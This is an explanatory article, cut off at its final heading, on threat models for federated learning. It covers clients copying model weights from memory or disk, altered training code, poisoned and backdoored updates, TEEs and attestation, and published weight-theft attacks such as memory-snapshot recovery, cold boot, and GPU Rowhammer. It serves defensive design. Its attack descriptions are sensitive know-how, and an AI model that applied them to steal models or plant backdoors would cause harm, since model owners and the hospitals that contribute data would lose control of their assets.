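# Threat models for federated learning: stealing the model from memory and altering the training code

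## How federated learning works and the two kinds of attack

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data that stays with many holders. Hospitals, banks or phones each train the model on their own records and send back only the changes to it, which a central machine combines. Google researchers coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), which was aimed at models that learn from what people type and photograph on their phones. Google later used the method for word prediction in its Android keyboard, and Apple used it for speech recognition in Siri. Other groups have trained models on hospitals' medical records and banks' payment data (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*).

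Federated learning lets data holders keep their data. But it exposes the model's owner to new risks, because the model and its training program run on computers that belong to someone else. Whoever administers one of these computers can try to copy the model from its memory. They can also change what the training program does or what it sends back. How much either attack can achieve depends on how the training works.

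### One training round

A *client* is a participant that holds data and trains the shared model on it. The *server* is the machine that sends out the shared model and combines what the clients return. It may or may not belong to the *model owner*, the party with a commercial or legal claim to the model. Training proceeds in rounds, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

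1. The server selects clients. Phones, for instance, may qualify only while they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Each selected client downloads the current *global model*, meaning the shared model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as they stand at that round, together with a training program.
3. The client runs the program on its local data and ends up with slightly different weights.
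4. The client returns its *update*, the change in the weights, and the server combines the updates. It may drop clients that take too long.
5. The server applies the combined update, which gives the global model for the next round.

The standard rule for combining is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the 2016 paper:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

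Here $t$ is the round number, and $w_{t+1}$ is the new global model, written as a list of weights. $K$ is the number of clients, and $k$ is the index of a client. Client $k$ has weights $w_{t+1}^{k}$ after its local training and holds $n_k$ training examples, while $n$ is the total number of examples on all clients. If only a sample of the clients trains in a round, the sum must run over that sample and $n$ must count only its examples, so that the fractions add up to one. For example, three hospitals with 600, 300 and 100 scans would contribute 60%, 30% and 10% of the new model.

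Because the fractions add up to one, the same rule also works on updates. Write $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$ for the update of client $k$, and the new global model is the old one plus the weighted average of the updates:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

This formula does not limit the size of any $\Delta_k$, and the server cannot directly check that $\Delta_k$ came from honest training.

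Within a round, each client repeats the update $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$. It takes a batch $b$ of its examples, computes the gradient $\nabla \ell$ (the direction in which the model's error on that batch grows fastest) and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, scaled by the learning rate $\eta$. With $B$ examples per batch and $E$ passes over its $n_k$ examples, a client takes $E n_k / B$ steps before it reports back. With 600 examples, five passes and batches of ten, it takes 300 steps.

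Local training reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with the images split at random among 100 clients. The network reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds when each client took 300 local steps per round, compared with 626 rounds when each took a single step. The reduction was smaller when most clients had images of only two digits, from 483 rounds to 229. The drawback for the model owner is that each client trains the model for hundreds of steps that the server cannot observe, and the server then receives one list of numbers.

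Averaging also depends on a common starting point. In the same paper, averaging two digit-recognition models gave a bad result when they had started from different random weights, but a model better than either when they had started from the same weights. Federated averaging therefore gives every selected client the complete current model at the start of each round. Unless some extra protection is in place, the weights sit in the memory of the client's own machine, so the client can copy them without breaking into anything.

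### A few organisations or millions of phones

Avent and colleagues distinguish *cross-silo* federations, whose clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, from *cross-device* federations, whose clients are phones or other consumer devices. As they describe them, the two types typically differ in ways that matter to an attacker.

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
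| Availability | almost always | a fraction at any time |
| Participation | may join every round | probably one round per task |
| Identity | the server can address each client by name | the server cannot address a particular client |
| Failures during a round | few | 5% of clients or more |

Federations vary widely in size. Foley, Sheller and colleagues (2022), in *OpenFL*, describe one in which 71 clinical sites trained a model to find the boundaries of brain tumours. Daly and colleagues describe a Japanese keyboard model that Google trained on phones for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. About 8.5 million phones contributed, out of 35.5 million that were available at some point.

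A dishonest hospital in a ten-member federation with equal datasets controls a tenth of the average in every round and sees each version of the model as it improves. A dishonest phone among 6,500 controls about 0.015% of one round's average and sees a version that is soon out of date. Either can do more damage than its share suggests, since a client can send a larger update than honest training would produce. But a hospital has a name, a contract and a reputation to lose, while the owner of a phone has none of these as far as the server can tell.

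Cross-device federated learning is also changing. The definition that Avent and colleagues proposed in 2019 required raw data to stay with the client. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) instead requires that clients control which computations may use their data, wherever these run. Google's newer keyboard system follows this definition: phones upload encrypted training data, and the training runs in protected server hardware. A phone in that system can still upload false data, but it no longer holds the model during training or runs the training code. In cross-silo projects on frameworks such as OpenFL, clients still do the training themselves, so both attacks apply in full.

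### Separating the two attacks

A *threat model* is a statement of what a project wants to protect, from whom, and what the attacker knows and can do. Avent and colleagues describe two client-side attackers, both with full administrative control of the machine. An honest-but-curious client follows the protocol but inspects everything it receives, including the global model, and can therefore copy the model. A malicious client inspects everything too, but also tampers with the training.

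Encrypted connections keep outsiders from reading the traffic between client and server, but they don't stop either kind of attack, because the client has to decrypt the model to train it. Parvanov and Shah, two Intel engineers who work on federated learning, describe what a dishonest client could do after that. It could steal the model by inspecting unencrypted memory or the files that the training program writes to disk. It could also change the training code that the model owner intended it to run, which might slow the training or bias the model.

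Intel's framework OpenFL, which began as a joint project with the University of Pennsylvania, addressed the two threats separately from the start. *OpenFL* (Reina, Gruzdev and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the framework, names three properties that federated learning needs from protected hardware. The first is *confidentiality of execution*, which protects against attacks such as "copying model IP out of memory as the training process executes". The second is *integrity of execution*, which protects against attacks that alter the code's behaviour. The third is *remote attestation*, which gives a distant party some proof that the intended code is running on the intended hardware. *Model IP* (intellectual property) covers any weights, architecture, training code and settings that the model owner wants to keep secret. OpenFL gives every participant the code and the training plan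 in advance, so in ordinary use the weights are the main secret left in memory.

Reina and colleagues took the three properties from Avent and colleagues, whose definitions are more exact and include two exceptions. Confidentiality means that the state of a running program remains secret unless the program itself publishes a message. Integrity means that nobody can affect the execution except by giving the program an input that it explicitly receives. Training data is such an input, so a client that feeds mislabelled images to unaltered training code corrupts the model without violating integrity. If the federation delivers the finished model to every client in readable form, confidentiality during training only delays when they can copy it.

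A project may reasonably want only one of secrecy and integrity. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) considers a group of hospitals that will all receive the trained model anyway, so it does not try to hide the model from them and aims only to detect any departure from the agreed training. The integrity guarantee of its protected-hardware design holds even if the machine's operator reads everything in memory. A company that sells its model would give secrecy a much higher priority.

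### Protected memory and remote attestation

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program's memory and encrypts it. The operating system, the machine's administrator and the software that manages virtual machines can still start or stop the program, but the processor is supposed to block them from reading its memory or tampering with it. Intel's SGX protects a single program, in a region called an enclave. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, which is then called a *confidential virtual machine*. In 2019 Avent and colleagues wrote that secure enclaves gave no access to graphics processors (GPUs), on which most large models train. Guo and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 has since extended the protected area to the GPU's own memory. How well the isolation holds depends on the particular hardware, and researchers have repeatedly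 extracted secrets from TEEs through side channels such as memory access patterns.

Remote attestation lets a distant model owner check whether a client's machine has a TEE and what runs inside it. When the protected environment starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of what it has loaded. For a confidential virtual machine, according to *Private Computation Space* (2026), the fingerprint covers the machine's state, its kernel, its boot configuration and the program itself. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that the client cannot use for forgeries, and the model owner compares it with the fingerprint of the expected code. Parvanov and Shah contrast this with the certificates that secure ordinary network connections, which identify the organisation running a machine but not the code on it. Attestation does not show that the program is free of faults, and Guo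 and colleagues point out that its usual form records the state at start-up and typically leaves out the training data.

Avent and colleagues outline a scheme that uses the three properties together to hide the model from the clients that train it. The server first checks by attestation that a client's TEE is running the expected training code. It then sends the global model encrypted so that only the code inside the TEE can decrypt it. The TEE encrypts the update before returning it. Without attestation, the server might give the decryption key to software imitating a TEE on an ordinary machine, whose owner could then read the model.

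### What each attack leaves behind

A client that copies the model still trains as agreed and returns an honest update, so the global model's accuracy is unaffected and the server has no measurement that could reveal the theft. Research on watermarks starts from this problem. *EmbTracker* (2026) assumes that malicious clients each have the full global model after every round and may leak it. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) gives every client a copy with its own hidden mark, so that the model owner can tell whose copy has leaked. Both methods work only after someone finds a suspicious model. If a thief only uses the copy in-house, the owner may never learn of it, and could not recall the copy even if they did.

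Altered training code can affect the global model only through the updates sent to the server, so it can leave a trace in them. The visibility of that trace depends on the attacker's aim. Avent and colleagues separate untargeted attacks, which lower the model's overall accuracy, from targeted attacks, which plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. In their example, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars, and the model learns to label cars with that mark as birds. Routine testing should catch a large drop in overall accuracy, but it can easily miss the backdoor because the model performs normally on pictures without the mark.

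Malicious updates are hard to spot because honest clients' updates also differ. In the experiment with handwritten digits, honest clients that held only two digits would have sent quite different updates from one another. Some federations also use *secure aggregation*, which combines updates so that the server sees only their sum. This protects the clients' privacy, but it also prevents the server from seeing what each client sent. Unlike a victim of copying, an owner who finds the damage can repair the model by going back to an earlier version and training again without the offending client.

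Each attack can also make the other easier. An attacker who can read the weights can more easily design a harmful update, and one who can change the training code could add a line that writes the decrypted weights to an ordinary file. The TEE would not prevent this, since the program inside it would be releasing the weights itself. The model owner can protect against this by checking the code's fingerprint before sending the model.

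## Deciding which attackers to plan for

A project can draw up its threat model in three steps. First, it lists its assets, which are the things someone could steal or damage. Then it lists the positions from which someone could reach those assets, such as system administrator at a hospital or operator of the hosted server. Finally, it records what a person in each position can read and change, and when. Judgements about who is honest should come last, because a project that starts with them may never write down what the supposedly honest people could do.

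GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls*, a guide for organisations setting up a federation, similarly recommends recording, for each boundary between participants, what crosses it, who has access to it and which control protects it. Its starter table lists seven risks, ranging from outside network attackers to malicious updates, but omits a participant copying the model. A vendor that adopted the table unchanged would therefore plan for poisoning but overlook model theft.

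### The ten-hospital example

Suppose that ten hospitals train a vendor's model to find tumours on scans. The model has 100 million parameters, or weights, of four bytes each, so one copy takes up 400 megabytes. Each hospital trains on an ordinary machine in its own server room. The vendor combines the updates by federated averaging on a server that it rents from a cloud company. The hospitals have equal amounts of data and all take part in every round, so each contributes a tenth of the average. All connections are encrypted.

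The vendor wants to keep the model IP secret and make sure the finished model behaves correctly. The hospitals want to protect their scans, which the updates can partly reveal. In *Separation of Powers in Federated Learning*, Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues (2021) reproduced three published attacks that reconstruct training images from updates.

The contract determines whether secrecy belongs on the list. NVIDIA, which maintains the open-source federated learning framework FLARE, points out that the trained model may belong to all participants or only to the owner of the initial model, depending on what they agree. In the example, the hospitals may use the finished model through the vendor's online service but never own the weights, so secrecy stays on the list.

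### Four capabilities

People often use "tampering with the client" for several different things. Honest training at one hospital can be written as

$$\Delta = T(w, D)$$

where $w$ is the global model that the hospital receives, $D$ is its training data, $T$ is the training program and $\Delta$ is the update that it returns. An attacker might be able to read $w$ in memory, replace the program $T$, replace the update $\Delta$ after the program has computed it, or replace the data $D$.

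Changing the code is the most powerful of the four. An altered program can write $w$ to a file, ignore $D$ and return any list of 100 million numbers as $\Delta$. Changing the code thus gives the attacker the effect of the other three, provided the server sends the model to the altered program.

Changing the update gives the same influence over the global model but doesn't reveal $w$. An attacker who cannot read the weights can still send random numbers or reverse the direction of the honest update, but planting a precise backdoor is harder without the current model.

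An attacker who changes only the data is more limited, because every update must still have the form $T(w, D')$, where $D'$ is false data and $T$ is the agreed program. Avent and colleagues therefore class data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning. They conjecture that update poisoning is provably stronger, though they knew of no formal result, and they expect the gap to depend on how many parameters the model has relative to its data. The gap is obvious when $T$ limits the size of its updates, since false data cannot push an update over the limit, but an attacker who replaces $\Delta$ can ignore the limit.

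Reading a client's memory doesn't by itself alter the training, but that memory may also contain the secret keys the client uses to identify itself to the server. With those keys, an attacker could send false updates in the hospital's name, so a leak from memory can lead to poisoning unless the design keeps the keys somewhere else.

An administrator of an ordinary machine has all four capabilities. An intact TEE stops the administrator from reading memory or changing the running code. It also protects the update if the program encrypts it before releasing it. The administrator can still supply false data, because the program has to accept data from outside the TEE.

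Data is not always the only input of this kind. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes a version of FLARE that runs the client in a locked-down confidential virtual machine, but the site's training data and local settings sit on unencrypted disk partitions. The hospital can edit the settings before the virtual machine starts, and NVIDIA warns that they could change how the program behaves. The hospital can also read the application logs, which would expose any secrets the training program wrote to them. A threat model should list these inputs and outputs separately, since "the client runs in a TEE" does not cover them.

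### What each position allows

The table below applies the procedure to the ten hospitals on ordinary machines, before any assumptions about honesty.

| Position | Can read | Can change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's data team | its own scans and labels | training data | before training, and between rounds if it can replace files |
| Hospital's system administrator | global model, training code, local data, local update | code, update and data at one hospital | every round |
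| Cloud host of the server | global model and all ten updates | server code, received updates, combined model | every round |
| Server operator at the vendor | the same as the cloud host | the same, plus the list of participants and, in some frameworks, the clients' code | before training and in every round |
| Network eavesdropper | timing and size of messages | nothing | whenever machines communicate |
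| Person with physical access to a hospital's machine | disks, and memory with suitable equipment | potentially everything on that machine | while access lasts |
| Supplier of software | whatever its software handles, at every site | code at every site, and through it updates and data | at installation and with each new version |

A hospital has two rows because people there have different powers. NVIDIA similarly distinguishes in FLARE between the data owner, who controls the private data, and the organisation's IT administrator, who sets up the machine and starts the client. Someone who labels scans but has no login on the training machine can only poison data, and such people may well outnumber the administrators. Avent and colleagues likewise suggest that many more clients may be able to poison data than to falsify updates directly, although they mainly discuss phones.

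The eavesdropper's row is almost empty because encryption protects the traffic during training, but it may not protect the setup beforehand. FLARE identifies each participant by a "startup kit", which contains a certificate and a private key, and NVIDIA mentions email as one way for a project's administrator to send out the kits. Somebody who intercepted a hospital's kit could try to connect as that hospital and receive the model. If that worked, the attacker would belong in a client's row instead.

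The threats on a client's own machine also depend on when the attacker acts. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* separates risks at deployment from risks while the program runs. At deployment, a malicious host can modify the program before it starts or delay when attestation and encryption take effect. During training, it can copy the model from memory or from checkpoints, which are intermediate versions saved to disk. A protection that starts only during training can't stop an attacker who acts at deployment.

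The supplier's row can apply even when the supplier is honest. Federated learning frameworks have to convert models into messages and back, and Python's usual tool for this can run code hidden in a message. NVIDIA wrote a replacement to prevent this in FLARE, its federated learning framework. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-24186* describes a flaw in that replacement that could let a malicious message run an attacker's code on the receiving machine. Cybersecurity Help's May bulletin, *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026), lists three flaws in FLARE, with code execution as the most serious consequence, and reports that a patch is available. An attacker who exploits such a flaw gains the powers of whoever runs the receiving machine. A project should therefore consider how quickly each site installs patches, as well as whether to trust the supplier.

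### How strong an attacker to assume

Two attackers in the same position can still differ in what they know and how often they can act. Avent and colleagues propose five dimensions for describing an attacker who wants to damage the model, though they do not claim the list is complete.

| Dimension | Possible values | Administrator of one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | false data, false updates, or manipulated inputs to the finished model | all three |
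| Model inspection | no access to the weights, an outdated version, or the current version | current version |
| Collusion | none, with participants in other rounds, or with participants in the same round | possible in the same round |
| Participation | a single round up to every round | every round |
| Adaptability | a fixed plan, or one that changes during training | can change during training |

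In the ten-hospital example, the administrator is at or near the strong end of every row. The owner of a single phone in a large federation would probably take part only once and would have no chance to adjust the attack.

Collusion is the hardest of these to judge from an organisation chart. If two of the ten hospitals hire the same IT contractor, one dishonest employee of that contractor controls a fifth of the average, even if the hospitals never agree to collude. The project should therefore count the separate groups who administer the machines, which may be fewer than the hospitals that signed the contract.

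Avent and colleagues argue that a defence that works against the strongest attacker, who can see the weights and send false updates, would also work against attackers who cannot see the weights and those who can only supply false data. But they suggest that such a defence may be stricter than necessary where attackers can only supply false data, and that a more specialised one might then do better. If hospitals train inside intact TEEs, false data is the relevant problem.

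A threat model also has to combine positions, since one attacker may hold several. Avent and colleagues give a precise example in which the attacker observes everything on the server without influencing it and also fully controls up to a fraction $\gamma$ of the clients. With ten hospitals, $\gamma = 0.1$ allows for one dishonest hospital and $\gamma = 0.2$ for two. A guarantee that holds at 0.1 may fail at 0.2, so the threat model should state the value of $\gamma$.

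### What existing systems assume

Designers of real systems disagree about whether to distrust the clients or the server. Reina and colleagues define OpenFL's server as a machine that every client trusts. OpenFL's *InfoSec Overview* adds that the server never sends executable code to a client. The hospitals can therefore inspect all the code before the first round, and a dishonest server operator could not introduce a new program partway through training. The operator could still send bad weights. The organisation that runs the server usually also checks and signs the participants' certificates, so it could admit a fake eleventh hospital.

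OpenFL on ordinary machines protects much less against dishonest clients. Parvanov and Shah write that stronger security needs either implicit trust between the participants or an explicit check of the code's integrity and confidentiality, and that relying on human judgement becomes impractical as federations grow. Trust may still be workable among ten hospitals with contracts and named administrators, but relying on it would be hard to defend for a vendor whose main asset is the model.

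FLARE can run under two nearly opposite sets of assumptions. For its ordinary form, NVIDIA assumes that every server and client is already physically secure, and leaves matters such as firewalls and data storage to each site's IT department. NVIDIA also treats local control as a basic principle, so a central authority cannot override a site's security decisions. This suits a hospital that wants to protect its patients' scans, but it gives the vendor no protection from the hospital, because the people in charge of the hospital's security could copy the model themselves.

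In the confidential version, NVIDIA no longer trusts the client's host. It fully trusts the person who builds the virtual machine's image, the computer they build it on, and the remote service that checks attestations and releases the decryption keys. Only the project's administrator may download the global model. These assumptions add at least three positions to the vendor's table, and whoever builds the image could compromise all ten hospitals at once. NVIDIA recommends this version for valuable models that must stay secret from all participants. For collaborators who trust one another and worry mainly about data privacy, it suggests a cloud deployment centred on secure aggregation. As of FLARE 2.7, the confidential version was still a technical preview.

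The agricultural federation in *Private Computation Space* trusts its participants much more. It runs on three farm sites in New York and ten weather stations in California. Its designers treat farmers, model developers and infrastructure providers as honest but curious. They argue that farmers will not poison the model because doing so would worsen the predictions they use themselves. The server runs in a TEE, but the clients are Raspberry Pis (small, inexpensive computers) without one. The threat model excludes side-channel and hardware attacks on the TEE and physical compromise of the farm devices.

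The argument about self-interest is reasonable for a farmer who would gain nothing from a worse model. It is weaker for a backdoor, which leaves ordinary predictions intact, and it doesn't apply to an intruder who has taken over a farm's computer. It also doesn't rule out theft, since copying a model doesn't make it less accurate. Theft is a small problem on the farms, because they receive the trained model anyway. A hospital in the ten-hospital example would have the same reason not to ruin the model, but it could save money by copying it.

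Cheng and colleagues designed their system, TRUDA, for benign participants and an attacker who targets the server, the opposite of what a vendor worried about its clients would assume. The attacker may control the operating system and the software that manages virtual machines, and may have physical access to the memory chips. The designers trust AMD's processor, but they also split and shuffle the updates among several protected servers in case the protection fails. TRUDA could help the hospitals keep their scans private from the vendor, but it is not designed to stop a hospital from copying the model and would not do so.

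HL7 Europe's *Requirements Federated Learning and mUlti-party computation Techniques for prostatE cancer* covers FLUTE, an EU-funded platform for hospitals. FLUTE builds on an earlier platform that supports several threat models. In one, all parties follow the protocol. In another, at least 80% of the parties, meaning the data owners and the server, are honest. With ten hospitals and a server, the 80% rule would allow two dishonest parties but not three. FLUTE's requirements also cover collusion among dishonest parties and a malicious TEE manufacturer. One suggested remedy is to combine processors from several manufacturers, so that the protection fails only if all of them are malicious.

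The phrase "protected by a TEE" does not always include protection against physical attacks. Cheng and colleagues include physical access to memory in their threat model, while the agricultural system's threat model excludes hardware attacks. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers finished models in use rather than federated training, also excludes physical attacks and side channels. In the ten-hospital example, the machines are in the hospitals' own server rooms, so a vendor that excludes physical attacks is again trusting the hospitals not to tamper with the machines.

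### If the hospital administrators are not honest

Suppose the vendor's first draft assumes that hospital administrators are honest. The vendor would then leave the administrator's row out of the capability table, and the remaining threats at a hospital would be mislabelled data, a burglar and faulty software. The vendor might reasonably respond with encrypted disks, locked server rooms and encrypted connections. None of these would stop a dishonest administrator, who knows the disk password, has a key to the room and runs the machine that decrypts the connection.

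| Capability of a hospital administrator | Draft assumption: honest | Dishonest, ordinary machine | Dishonest, intact TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the global model in memory | ruled out | yes, in every round | no |
| Change the training code | ruled out | yes | no |
| Change the update directly | ruled out | yes, to any values | no, if the TEE encrypts it |
| Change the training data | ruled out | yes | yes |
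| Stop the training | ruled out | yes | yes |

The last row is included because a TEE cannot keep a machine running. NVIDIA makes the same point about finished models, noting that the operator of a protected machine can still switch it off or block its network connection. Losing one hospital out of ten would slow the project or reduce its data, which is usually less harmful than having the model stolen.

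The assumption is also more demanding than it sounds, because it has to hold at every hospital. If each of $m$ administrators independently has a probability $p$ of being dishonest, the probability that at least one of them is dishonest is

$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

With an invented value of 2% for $p$, this comes to 18% with one administrator per hospital and 45% with three. A single dishonest administrator can steal the whole model, though that person controls only a tenth of the average. Stolen passwords increase the risk. Avent and colleagues also count intruders who break into a client's machine as client-side attackers, so ten honest administrators are not enough if one has a weak password.

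A safer draft for the example would assume that up to two hospital administrators are dishonest, may work together, and can act in every round. It would also assume they can do anything on their own machines that the hardware does not prevent, including supplying false scans. It could still list the vendor's staff, the cloud host, the processor's manufacturer and the software suppliers as trusted, but it should name each one so that the hospitals and the vendor can object before training starts.

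## Estimating what an attacker can copy from memory

Ordinary federated learning gives each client the full global model in every round it joins, so a dishonest client can keep a copy. *A Distributed Trust Framework for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Abramson, Hall and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges this weakness in its own system, which trains a model on mental health data. The system checks digital credentials to confirm that each participant is a real hospital, but a real hospital can still store a copy of the model after training it.

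In the ten-hospital example, an administrator could copy 400 megabytes per round. Over 100 rounds of training, the copies would total 40 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. *FedCIP* (Liang and Wang, 2023) describes a client like this, which keeps leaking each new global model but otherwise behaves normally.

Reading memory matters as a separate attack when the vendor has hidden the model from the client, for example by running the training in a TEE. It also matters when the thief is an outsider with some access to a client's machine, such as a researcher who shares the hospital's GPU, an intruder or a repair technician. How much an outsider can copy depends on what the training program keeps in memory and which parts of that memory they can reach.

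### What a training process holds

Adam, a widely used training method, stores two running averages for every weight, one of the weight's gradient and one of that gradient squared. With 100 million weights and four bytes per number, the averages take up $2 \times 100{,}000{,}000 \times 4$ bytes, or 800 megabytes. The table gives rough sizes for one hospital, assuming batches of 16 scans with 512 by 512 pixels each.

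| Item | Size | Use to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 400 MB | the model itself, as it stands at that step |
| Gradients | 400 MB | clues about the current batch of scans |
| Adam's running averages | 800 MB | smoother continuation of the training |
| Starting weights of the round, if the client keeps them to compute its update | 400 MB | the global model exactly as the server sent it |
| Current batch | 17 MB | patients' scans |
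| Intermediate results of the calculation | depends on the architecture and batch size | clues about the model and the scans |
| Architecture, training code and settings | usually small | what a thief needs to run or retrain the model |

An attacker needs only the weights and the architecture to run the model. A checkpoint on disk that also includes Adam's averages would be about 1.2 gigabytes. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 would shrink them from 400 to 200 megabytes, and the copy would be just as useful.

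On a machine with a GPU, the weights sit mostly in the GPU's own memory during training. They also pass through main memory when the client loads the global model and when it prepares its update. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Psychiatry* that the GPU stores the weights of successive layers one after another with no markers between them, so a thief needs information from main memory to tell where each layer starts and ends. A hospital in an OpenFL federation already has this information because it received the training code before the first round, but an outsider may not have it.

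In *Confidential Deep Learning*, VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues (2019) assume that a user who controls a device will succeed in copying a model's weights or structure if they are ever unencrypted in memory or storage that the user's operating system can reach. They were writing about finished models on phones, but the assumption is also sensible for training on a hospital's server, and the evidence on administrators supports it.

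### Administrators, disks and physical access

An administrator can take a snapshot of a running program's memory. If the program runs in an ordinary virtual machine, whoever controls the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, can too. Turning the snapshot into a working model takes some effort, but Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues automated the process. They built their tool, AiP, for investigators who need to examine a model after an accident. It finds the model's main object in a snapshot of main memory, follows the links from it to each layer's weights in main or GPU memory, and loads the recovered model into a new program.

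AiP recovered all 30 models in the evaluation with 100% accuracy, including some with about 94 million weights, close to the size of the hospitals' model. The longest recovery took just under six hours. In one experiment, the researchers took the snapshots while the models were still training on new images, and the recovered models had exactly the same accuracy as the originals. AiP relies on standard software such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, so a vendor could defeat it by redesigning the software down to the level of the GPU, but few would find that practical.

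A recovered model may still be hard to modify without the program that defines it. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Achieving Zen* that earlier recovery tools neglected this program, and they try to recover it too. This hardly matters when a participating hospital steals the model, because the hospital usually has the program already.

Copying a model from disk can be easier than copying it from memory. A complete, unencrypted checkpoint is an exact copy of the model at the moment the training program saved it, and an attacker can take it after training has stopped. Swap files are less predictable. When main memory runs short, the operating system moves some of its contents to disk, and these may include weights. An old swap file could therefore contain anything from a few fragments to most of a model.

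An attacker with physical access can also try a cold boot attack, which relies on memory chips briefly holding their contents after the power goes off. *DeepFreeze* (2021) describes one against a small commercial device that runs machine-learning models. The recovered data contained errors. The description of the architecture was easy to repair because it follows a strict format, but weights have no such format, so some of the recovered values could differ from the originals. An attacker could also record the traffic between the processor and the GPU, which *Hermes Attack* (2020) used to rebuild models as accurate as the originals. Encrypting the traffic would prevent this, though the administrator of an ordinary machine would still have easier ways to copy the model.

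### Other users of the same machine

Someone without administrator rights may still be able to run programs on the machine, and in the past could sometimes read what the previous program had left in the GPU's memory. *CUDA Leaks* (2013) showed this on early NVIDIA cards, which did not erase memory between programs. The second program recovered all of the first program's data if it requested exactly as much memory as the first had released, and only part of the data otherwise. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), manufacturers have since fixed many flaws of this type.

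Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found in *LeftoverLocals* that some other GPUs, made by AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, did not clear a small, fast area called local memory. Google confirmed the same flaw in some Imagination GPUs, while NVIDIA and Arm said theirs were unaffected. On one AMD card, an attacker could read about 5.5 megabytes at a time, or 181 megabytes over one query to a language model with seven billion weights, which was enough to reconstruct the model's answer to another user. But even the weights of the model's last layer were too large to steal whole, so the attack took them from a public copy of the same model. Against a secret model, the attack would be much better at revealing the data than at copying the weights.

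Causing memory faults is a more powerful method. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in a neighbouring row flip. Attackers first used this to damage data, but *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) used it to steal weights. Whether a bit flips depends partly on the bits directly above and below it. The attacker therefore places a vulnerable bit of their own, set to 0, between a secret bit of the model and another bit of their own, set to 1. After the hammering, the attacker's 0 becomes a 1 if the secret bit is 1, and usually stays 0 otherwise. The attacker reads only their own memory and does not alter the model.

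Rakin and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18, an image-recognition model with 11 million eight-bit weights. They focused on the top bit of each weight, which shows whether the weight is positive or negative. They trained a substitute model, using the stolen bits to limit the values each weight could take. This required knowing the architecture and having about 8% of the original training data. The last column shows how often the original model correctly classified images that the attacker had used the substitute to alter in order to fool it.

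| What the attacker had | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement with the original | Original's accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | 72.7% | 73.6% | 62.6% |
| Top bits after 3.9 days | 77.0% | 78.2% | 54.8% |
| Top bits after 7.8 days | 85.4% | 87.0% | 12.5% |
| Top bits after 10.4 days | 88.7% | 90.6% | 2.2% |
| The original model | 93.2% | 100% | 0% |

After 10.4 days, the attacker had about 90% of the top bits, which made up only about 11.5% of all the bits in the model. The copy was less accurate on a harder dataset with 100 kinds of object, scoring 59.8% against the original's 69.7%. VGG-11 has 132 million weights, which makes it closer in size to the hospitals' model, and a copy based on its top bits reached 79.8% accuracy against the original's 90.0%.

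This attack would be a poor way to copy a model during training. The model in the experiment had already been trained, so its weights stayed the same for all ten days. In a federation, the weights change after every batch, and the attacker would end up with bits from thousands of slightly different models. DeepSteal is more relevant to the vendor's online service after training ends.

More recent attacks on GPU memory are fast enough to avoid this problem. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to corrupt the attacker's own page table, the list that tells the GPU which parts of memory a program may use. Redirecting an entry in this table let an ordinary user read and write all of the GPU's memory. The researchers copied about 16 gigabytes of language-model weights in roughly a minute and a half. At that speed, copying the hospitals' model would take two to three seconds.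 Training might update the weights a few times during the copying, but each update is usually small, so the copy would probably still work well.

Lin, Yan and colleagues demonstrated the full attack on only one type of GPU, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, with error correction turned off. They used the stolen weights to identify the language model's family, but left recovering a working model to future research. The attacker must be able to run programs on the same GPU as the victim.

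Error correction, which NVIDIA recommends as the main defence, is weaker than it seemed. It repairs single flipped bits and detects pairs of them. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that causes up to 500 times as many flips per gigabyte as the strongest earlier GPU attack. Three flips close together could get past error correction undetected. When error correction did detect two flips, the GPU took about ten milliseconds to shut down, and the attacker could use the corrupted data in that time. This was enough to take over an A6000 with error correction switched on. However, detected errors crashed the GPU about once an hour, which could give the attack away.

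Both attacks apply to workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. As of May 2026, Lin, Yan and colleagues knew of no Rowhammer attack on the memory in NVIDIA's larger server GPUs. A hospital that trains on a workstation card can remove most of this risk by letting nobody else use the machine during the project. This doesn't protect the model from the hospital's own administrator, who doesn't need Rowhammer. If the vendor moves the training into a TEE, the pattern of memory accesses may still leak information even when the memory is encrypted, as *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes for some custom chips.

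### What a copy is worth at different rounds

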